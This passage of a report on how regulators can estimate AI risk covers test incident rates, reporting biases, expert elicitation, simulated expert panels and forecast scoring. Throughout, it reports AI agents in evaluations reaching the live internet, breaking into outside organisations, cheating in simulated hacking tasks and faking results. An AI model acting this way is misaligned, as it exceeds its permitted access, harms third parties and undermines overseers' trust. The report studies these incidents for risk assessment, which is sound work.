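| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Estimate with the same prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 1.1% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.5% |

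The pooled figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the figure would have been higher, even though no model would have behaved differently.

The interval is also too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, but most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records the whole episode as one incident. The count could be 19 actions, 10 runs or 1 incident, but only the number of runs should be divided by the total of 122 runs.

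### From a test to a public product

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Mistakes in some of its prompts led the agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not cover how they might use the open internet.

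An official would need at least two more numbers to estimate the rate for a public product from the test result. Suppose that one task in 1,000 resembles AISI's exercise, that a model misbehaves on 8.5% of those, and that the filters miss a tenth of its attempts. Misbehavior would then get past the filters in about one in 120,000 tasks. Only the 8.5% is based on data, and those data come from a mixture of seven models.

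OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the July attack as unsafe. Anthropic claims that its own guardrails would have blocked the behaviour in its three break-ins. Marcus accepts that an attack with the guardrails off is a kind of upper bound, but he expects OpenAI's guardrails to be as permeable as all others built so far. An official who shares his doubt can replace the tenth with a larger number, such as a half, which gives a rate of about one in 24,000.

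None of this discounting applies if the proposition is about breaches during testing, because the test conditions are then the conditions of interest. Developers routinely test models with the filters off, and AISI warns that agents may cause harm in such internal or privileged settings.

Rates from other tests differ widely, partly because the testers counted different things. AISI also studied how often models try to cheat in its simulated hacking exercises, either by leaving the scope of the task or by doing something the rules prohibit. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models, with 475 runs for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the company's three break-ins to six of the runs it reviewed, a far lower rate.

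| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cheating study, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts to break the rules inside a simulation | 12.6% |
| AISI's July exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% (1 of 35) |
| Anthropic's review, all Claude models | Runs with unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) |

An official who used "misbehaviour in testing" as her reference class could support almost any figure from this table. She has to define the event before looking for a rate that matches it.

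### From event to report

A regulator sees reports, and the chance of a report is a product:

chance of a report = chance that the event occurs × chance that someone detects it × chance that they disclose it

Detection was poor in 2026. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed such access and some use of the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed from April to July, and the two victims the company reached had noticed nothing either.

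Incidents may also go undisclosed. Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, supplied the test environments where Anthropic's three cases happened. When a reporter asked whether clients beyond those already public had the same problem, Irregular declined to give details, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

These two terms determine how much a month without reports should lower the estimate. Suppose the official thinks it 50% likely that a serious breakout occurred somewhere last month. If developers detect 40% of breakouts and disclose half of those, she has a one-in-five chance of hearing about any given breakout. Hearing nothing should then lower her probability only to 44%. If 91% of breakouts reached her, as with wildlife collisions in aviation, hearing nothing would lower it to 8%.

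A month with many reports can mislead just as easily. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, other developers searched their old records. If the share of breakouts that are found and reported rises from 10% to 50%, reports increase fivefold even if agents break out no more often. The official can reduce this error by dating each incident to when it happened. Anthropic's cases then fall between April and July, and she should compare those months only with others whose records were searched as thoroughly.

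Reporting rules also affect the count. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that broad or vague duties to report can discourage people from reporting or overwhelm the system with inconsistent data. They recommend making reports mandatory for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary for the rest. This also helps anyone updating a probability, because the count of mandatory reports depends less on companies' willingness to talk than the count of voluntary ones, so its meaning is fairly stable from year to year.

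Even complete incident reporting would leave out exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. If those cases came from ten million tasks, the rate is about one in 230,000, but if they came from a billion, it is about one in 23 million. Drug regulators have the same problem and partly work around it by screening reports with Bayesian methods. Incident counts can also mislead about trends, because if incidents double while use quadruples, agents have become safer per task. A regulator could fix much of this by requiring developers to report the number of agent runs alongside the incidents.

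### Reports with a shared cause

An official can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Three independent reports with a ratio of 5 each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the second and third share a cause with the first, their ratios might be only 1.5 each, and the product is 5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 11. An official who starts at a probability of 10% would reach 93% in the first case and 56% in the second.

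Three of the summer's cases fit this pattern. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular told The Record that "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" caused all three. Suppose the proposition is that AI developers in general can't contain their agents during tests. After Anthropic's report, the official knows that a widely used evaluator had a faulty set-up, so she might put the chance of a similar report from another client at 0.9 if the proposition is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

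The same three reports are less redundant as evidence about tendency. Each company trained its own models, and in each case a model that found an open path then attacked a real organisation. The paths were open for the same reason, but that reason doesn't explain why the models took them. However, the models had similar tasks, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so a ratio of 5 for every report would be too high. The official therefore has to judge dependence separately for each proposition.

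The Hugging Face and AISI cases did not come from Irregular's error, so they deserve more weight as evidence about containment. They still overlap with each other and with the other cases, since GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both and Mythos 5 appears in AISI's findings as well as Anthropic's.

Duplicate reports deserve no weight. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), added to the same monitor three weeks later, covers only the Anthropic cases. Anyone who updates on each new entry counts Anthropic's break-ins twice. Only the later entry's new information, about the company's response, should change the estimate.

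### What near misses show

Cowen treats the absence of harm as a reason to worry less, while many safety specialists treat a near miss as a reason to worry more. Both can be right, because a near miss is evidence about how often dangerous events happen and about how often they end in disaster. It shows that one happened and that it ended without disaster.

Suppose the official considers two possible worlds equally likely. In the fragile one, each breakout has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and in the robust one it has a 1% chance. Before she has any record, she estimates a 5.5% chance that the next breakout will cause serious harm. One harmless breakout is almost as likely in the fragile world (90%) as in the robust one (99%), so her estimate falls only to 5.3%. Ten harmless breakouts in a row have a 35% chance in the fragile world and a 90% chance in the robust one, so after ten her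 estimate falls to 3.5%.

But she has also learned that breakouts are common. If she had expected one a year and now expects ten, the chance of serious harm over a year rises from 5.5% to about 25%, even though each breakout now looks less dangerous. Cowen's third update is therefore sound for harm per incident, though one incident supports it only weakly, and it doesn't show that total risk has fallen.

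How close a near miss came also matters. AISI found that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a vigilant person rather than a technical barrier. A maintainer who spots malicious code once might be tired and miss it the next time. An official could therefore treat such a case as weaker evidence for the robust world than a case in which a filter would have stopped every repetition.

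### Old data about models since replaced

AISI's figures describe models from the summer of 2026, before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If an old model could break into a network, its successors very probably can too, but an official can soon infer very little from an old model's failure. Evidence about how models tend to behave is harder to apply to newer models, because they may behave better or worse.

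The evidence on Astra is mixed. AISI found that in simulations it carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks it is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models hint at improvement from older models to newer ones, because the oldest model involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

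One method of discounting is to multiply the old counts by a weight between zero and one, which statisticians call a power prior. At a weight of 0.25, AISI's 10 runs out of 122 count as 2.5 out of 30.5. The estimate hardly moves, from 8.5% to 9.5%, but it now rests on far fewer runs and gives way more easily to new data. Suppose a new model then completes 40 runs of the same exercise without any unsanctioned action:

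| Treatment of the old runs | Weight | Estimate after 40 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | 1 | 6.4% |
| Discount | 0.25 | 4.2% |
| Discard | 0 | 1.2% |

The weight has a large effect on the estimate, so whoever uses this method should choose it before seeing the new results. A simple rule would be to halve it with each generation of models. A better one would be to choose the weight that would have best predicted each earlier generation's results from those of the generation before. Neither rule helps when models are changing steadily in a known direction, because discounting makes an estimate less certain but does not shift it. An official with good evidence of a trend has to adjust the rate itself.

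### Doubt about the argument itself

For catastrophic risks there is usually no rate to start from, and the estimate rests on an argument, such as a developer's case that its monitoring would catch a model attempting sabotage. If the argument is sound, the risk may be tiny. The official must also allow for the possibility that it isn't:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it has failed × risk if failed)

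Suppose the risk is 0.1% if an argument is sound and 5% if it fails. If an assessor is 95% confident in the argument, her total estimate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.35%. If an incident cuts her confidence to 85%, the total becomes 0.84%. Her estimate more than doubles, although she still thinks the argument probably holds and the argument still implies a risk of 0.1%. This could explain why Anthropic raised its rating in August while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported the lower one.

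Bayes' theorem also shows how strong the evidence from an incident must be to lower her confidence from 95% to 85%. The odds that the argument is sound would fall from 19:1 to about 5.7:1, so the incident must be a little over three times as likely if the argument has failed as if it is sound. A break-in that goes unnoticed for months could well meet that standard when the argument depends on noticing break-ins. An incident that has no bearing on any of the argument's premises should leave her confidence unchanged, however serious it is.

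In this example, the possibility that the argument fails accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total risk at 95% confidence and nine-tenths at 85%. Refining the argument until the sound case implies a risk of 0.01% instead of 0.1% lowers the total at 95% confidence only from 0.35% to 0.26%. The 5% risk assumed if the argument fails matters far more. At 85% confidence, the total is 0.24% if other safeguards would limit that risk to 1%, and 3.1% if there are no other safeguards and the risk is 20%. Developers' published arguments concentrate on why the main case holds, so a regulator may have to ask specifically what would happen if it did not.

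## Where would the probabilities come from?

In the worked examples, the official made up every prior and likelihood ratio herself. There are too few real cases to supply these numbers, and attackers rarely publish their failures, so most figures in AI risk estimates come from experts. *Structured expert elicitation* is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' probabilities. It is meant to avoid the usual faults of committees, such as deferring to whoever speaks first.

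### The steps of an elicitation

In a small pilot by the research organisation SaferAI, for example, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much language models help criminals to create malware (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025).

The organisers of an elicitation start by defining the quantity, so that experts who give different numbers disagree about the same thing. In the pilot, experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group that had tricked its way into a large company by email would succeed in creating malware with a model's help. They had to assume that a particular task was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers took five such tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.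 They also gave every expert the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without a model. Even so, two participants misread the question, and the researchers discarded their answers.

Next, experts train, typically by answering practice questions and then seeing the correct answers. This teaches many of them that their ranges are too narrow. The two-hour pilot had time for only a brief warm-up.

Each expert then makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. In SaferAI's later, larger study, the experts gave four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is supposed to reduce systematic errors in how sure they claim to be.

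The experts then read each other's estimates, discuss them and revise their own in private. The pilot allowed seven and a half minutes for the first estimate of each task, five for discussion and two and a half for revision. The organisers then combine the revised estimates; in the pilot, they took the mean. The pilot's experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with models from early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

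The pilot split its experts into two groups with the same question, briefing and baseline, so comparing their estimates shows how much the result depends on who takes part. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that the two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That difference is larger than the uplift the experts attributed to the models of the time, so a regulator who had convened only one of the groups could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether there was any uplift.

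### Delphi and IDEA

In a *Delphi study*, experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and estimate again. The RAND research institute developed the method in the 1950s. In its classic form, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary after each round, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. The experts never need to meet, so the method suits large groups. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but estimates can also converge because experts tire of defending unusual ones.

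SaferAI used a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts talk to each other directly to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. The organisers then combine their final estimates mathematically.

How a regulator combines experts' estimates can matter a great deal. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the results of a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Neither is the correct summary, because the median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are, while a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. A regulator should choose between them before seeing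 the answers, since otherwise it can choose whichever suits its policy.

### Should some experts count for more?

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each test question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall between her lowest and highest values on about nine questions in ten. If it did so on only four of ten questions, her score for statistical accuracy would be close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert has about a one in 7,000 chance of doing that badly. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do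 well by making every range enormous. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose three experts estimate the probability of a serious attack at 2%, 5% and 20%. Their equal-weight average is 9%. Weighting the experts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, based on their answers to test questions, would roughly halve the estimate to 4.4% without any new evidence about attacks.

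Weighted combinations usually predicted better than equal-weight ones in early comparisons, but many of those comparisons used the same questions to choose the weights and to grade the results, which favours weighting. The decision analyst Robert Clemen made this objection in 2008, and the advantage looked much weaker when he graded the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test, setting the weights on some of each study's test questions and grading the combinations on the rest. In most studies, weighting did better on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. It was less statistically accurate than equal weighting on the new questions, but scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower.

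This is a reasonable trade for someone who needs a precise forecast. It is less attractive to a regulator concerned mainly with rare disasters, because narrowing the range too far can exclude them. The choice of weights may also make little difference. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the published weighted median was close to the equal-weight median of 120 mm.

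The best-known use of weighted elicitation in an emergency began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano started erupting in 1995. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, brought Cooke's method to the scientists advising the authorities. They estimated the probabilities of events such as an explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, and officials used the combined figures when deciding on alert levels and access to dangerous areas. The scientists could give advice without first having to agree, which is valuable in a crisis. The case shows that the method is workable under pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether the weights improved the advice, because nobody could rerun the eruption with equal weights.

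For AI, good test questions are hard to find. Skill at predicting benchmark scores may be only weak evidence of skill at predicting what criminals will do with a model. But testing institutes could draw questions from their unpublished results. For example, after measuring how often a model completes an attack, an institute could ask its experts to estimate the figure before telling them.

### From a hacking scenario to annual damage

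The pilot estimated one step of one kind of attack. SaferAI then built *risk models*, which break the path to a harm into factors that experts can estimate separately, for nine kinds of attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it in six steps:

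1. *Choose the scenarios.* The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept a representative set. It runs from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. One scenario is a ransomware attack on a small business by a moderately skilled group.
2. *Build a model of each.* Every model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage, given success at the one before.
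3. *Estimate the baseline.* Historical data and expert review supply figures for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI.
4. *Choose indicators of AI capability.* From two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.
5. *Estimate the uplift.* Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
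6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible annual damage instead of a single figure.

Because the factors are multiplied, small changes in them compound, and so do errors in estimating them. Suppose 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 30%, the expected damage rises to about $57 million.

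The simulation takes all the factors from one expert before it moves on to another. If an expert thinks AI will attract many more attackers and make each attack more harmful, the simulation keeps those beliefs together. Drawing each factor from a different expert would hide some of the worst outcomes.

Each model is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked quantities in which arrows show what depends on what, with the benchmark scores at the top. When a new AI model scores higher, an analyst can change the score and read off a new distribution of damage without consulting the experts again. However, Murray and colleagues kept the networks simple, so they can't be used for some inferences, such as how success at one stage of an attack should change the probability of success at another. An official could use the networks to update on a test result, but to update on an incident like the Hugging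 Face break-in, she would have to go back to the experts or extend the model.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. This is realistic if the attackers run a freely downloadable model or defeat a public product's filters. The damage figures therefore don't account for any harm that safeguards could prevent.

### Where SaferAI's experts disagreed

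Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger study, and nine took part. The nine considered only the small-business ransomware scenario, but its ten factors, with five levels of capability for each, could still require 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a reason. Superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record on resolved questions, ran the discussion between the two rounds.

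The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability that starts at 25% can't rise more than fourfold, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts also seem to have been unsure what an AI's ability to solve a hard puzzle implies about crime.

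The experts also varied in how they handled their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers measured the correlation between the width of the range and the best guess's distance from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. One expert's figure for a factor was three times lower than the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Slips like these are easy to make in a long questionnaire, and with only nine experts, each slip can affect the result.

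For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs.

The two exceptions were espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the study uses a distribution with this average:

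average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $1 million, with a range from $0.1 million to $20 million and an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert leaves the most likely value alone but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2.5 million, the average falls to about $1.2 million. The model's risk estimate then drops sharply, entirely because the range is narrower.

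Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because critics can identify which estimate they reject. The methodology paper adds that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage can be checked against losses in the following years, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. Both are good reasons to publish the model, but a regulator that wanted to set a legal limit on expected damage would need much better estimates.

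### A forecast that contains its own update

The Forecasting Research Institute put a related question about biology to a larger panel. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters of the probability that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The panel then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

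The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. In a separate scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

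Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

A conditional forecast is an update agreed in advance. An expert who says "0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes this test" has already stated her posterior for a pass, and the two numbers imply a likelihood ratio of about five.

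Her two numbers constrain each other. The 0.3% has to average over the possibility that AI passes and the possibility that it does not. If she gives AI a 10% chance of passing in time, her estimate for a world where it fails must be about 0.17%. And she can't have thought a pass more than 20% likely, since that possibility alone would then contribute more than 0.3%. An official who knows that AI has passed, and who accepts the expert's conditional forecast, can no longer use 0.3% as the current risk. (The published figures are medians across many people, so they need not fit together as neatly as one person's should.)

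As with an if-then threshold, people commit themselves before they know whether the result will be inconvenient. If they later want to treat the result as unimportant, they have to explain why they changed their minds.

The explanation may be good. The forecasters who expected AI to reach this level only after 2030 may have imagined that such a system would be far more capable in other ways too. If AI passed early because the test was easier than they thought, the result is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed. But an early pass also suggests that later models will be stronger by 2028 than they expected, which is a reason to go above 1.5%. An official could treat the conditional forecast as the default and require anyone who departs from it to give a written reason.

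The safeguards forecast also needs a carefully worded question. A government might introduce DNA screening because it has learned of a plot. Screening would then be a sign of higher risk, even though it lowers the risk of an attack. To estimate what a policy achieves, forecasters have to be asked what would happen if the government adopted it with everything else unchanged.

Conditional forecasts can also cover experiments that nobody has run yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a prediction that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of one laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI. A regulator can use such a figure to decide whether the experiment is worth funding.

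### A model of one kind of bioterrorism

The forecasting panel gave its probabilities directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) instead uses a model with six parameters: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. The model, built for the research institute GovAI, covers only "lone wolves", meaning groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

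Righetti considers a scenario in which a controlled trial finds that AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The number of people able to carry out such an attack then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises less, by a factor of about seven, partly because most of the additional people are in groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

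| | Forecasting Research Institute | GovAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Lone-wolf epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths |
| Method | Direct estimates from a panel | Six parameters, multiplied |
| Baseline per year | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| With the AI capability | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Increase | About 5 times | About 7 times |

The two sets of figures are close, but they are for different events. GovAI's model excludes laboratory accidents, states and larger groups, and it includes smaller epidemics. The two studies are also not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run his survey.

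Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and supplied their own estimates. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report already contained his figures, so the reviewers' estimates support his less strongly than eleven estimates made without seeing his would.

Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a nearly hundredfold range. The share of people who would try to cause an epidemic is an especially uncertain input. He puts it at about 0.3 in a million per year for people with laboratory PhDs in biology. If the true figures for all groups were ten times higher, the low probabilities in the model would also rise about tenfold. Better tests of AI can't reduce this uncertainty, because they don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

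The model may still be good enough for some decisions. Righetti estimates that the AI capability would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even the reviewers' lower estimates would give a developer a strong reason to add safeguards, so the two sides could agree to add them despite disagreeing about the probability.

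### Language models as substitute experts

Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, which is too long for an official who has to respond to an incident within a week. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes, so several researchers have tried using one as a panel of experts.

SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional personas and compared its estimates with those of the nine humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the risk model multiplied the factors, so the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed with each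 other less than the humans did. If the humans are right, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts probably understate the risk.

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. For the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 across three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other systems' scores.

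These results are impressive, but the task is fairly easy because a panel that recognises the system's name can place it between a weaker and a stronger one. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation within each type of task dropped to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. The high correlations also partly reflect obvious differences between tasks. On BountyBench, GPT-5.1 reached a correlation of 0.97 overall, but the average within each type of task was only 0.71. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

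The same researchers repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and found that some of the gap between the human and simulated experts' estimates came from the wording of the question. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The experts were supposed to start from $550,000, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Testing a draft questionnaire on a language model therefore looks like a cheap way to find ambiguities before paying human experts to answer it.

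Treating five personas as five experts is harder to justify. In the first round of the repeated study, personas running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panel had exchanged arguments, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A panel like this is closer to one expert who has answered five times. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models.

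Even using many different models does not make their answers independent. Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For human researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. Treating the 241 answers as independent would suggest that their average is accurate to within about half a percentage point. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

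Agreement with human experts has the same weakness, because a language model and a human panel that have read the same threat reports can repeat the same mistakes. SaferAI's study appeared after the training cut-offs of the two leading models that Lorenz and Fritz used, so those models can't have memorised its results, but their training data could still have included the assumptions behind them. The models also don't err in a consistent direction, so an official can't correct their estimates by adding a fixed margin. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower figures than the humans for quantities, while Claude Opus 4.1 predicted a larger increase in attackers and attempts at the higher levels of capability.

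Simulated panels have an advantage for updating because they can answer again without remembering their previous estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study with observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An official could run a panel with and without a new incident report and see how far the probability moves. If it goes from 5% to 8%, the implied likelihood ratio is about 1.7. She could then ask human experts whether they would have chosen the same ratio.

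## Can such probabilities be shown to be calibrated?

Checking an official's calibration requires a set of forecasts, which should also be checked for *discrimination*, meaning that she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. An official who knows that 60% of the warnings she receives turn out to be real, and who answers "60%" every time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which warning to act on.

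### Scoring a set of forecasts

A *scoring rule* combines both qualities in one number. For the Brier score, take the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. For the logarithmic score, take the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, and drop the minus sign. Lower is better for both. Here are five invented forecasts for one year:

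| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a set hacking test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| A developer reports a breakout | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Criminals use a public model in a major break-in | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| An AI agent shuts down a hospital | 5% | No | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| A developer withdraws a released model | 10% | Yes | 0.81 | 2.30 |
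| Average | | | 0.19 | 0.61 |

Suppose a colleague said 60% for all five questions. Three of the five events happened, so he is perfectly calibrated on this set, but his Brier score is 0.24 and his log score is 0.67. The official scores better, despite her bad miss on the last question, because she discriminated well among the other four.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If she had given the last event 1% instead of 10%, her Brier average would be 0.22, still better than her colleague's, but her logarithmic average would be 1.07, much worse than his. If she had given it 0%, her logarithmic average would be infinite. A regulator worried about disasters that officials dismiss as nearly impossible therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

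Under both rules, an official gets the best score on average by stating what she believes. If she believes *p* and states *q*, her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The second part is the penalty for misstating her belief, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. This penalty is tiny at low probabilities. If the correct figure is 0.1% and she says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but the penalty is only 0.00008 on average.

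Scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a standing test, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best AI systems have probably caught up, though it warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. A regulator can therefore get competent forecasts cheaply on questions like those in the test, but no one can score forecasts of extinction.

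### The case against extinction probabilities

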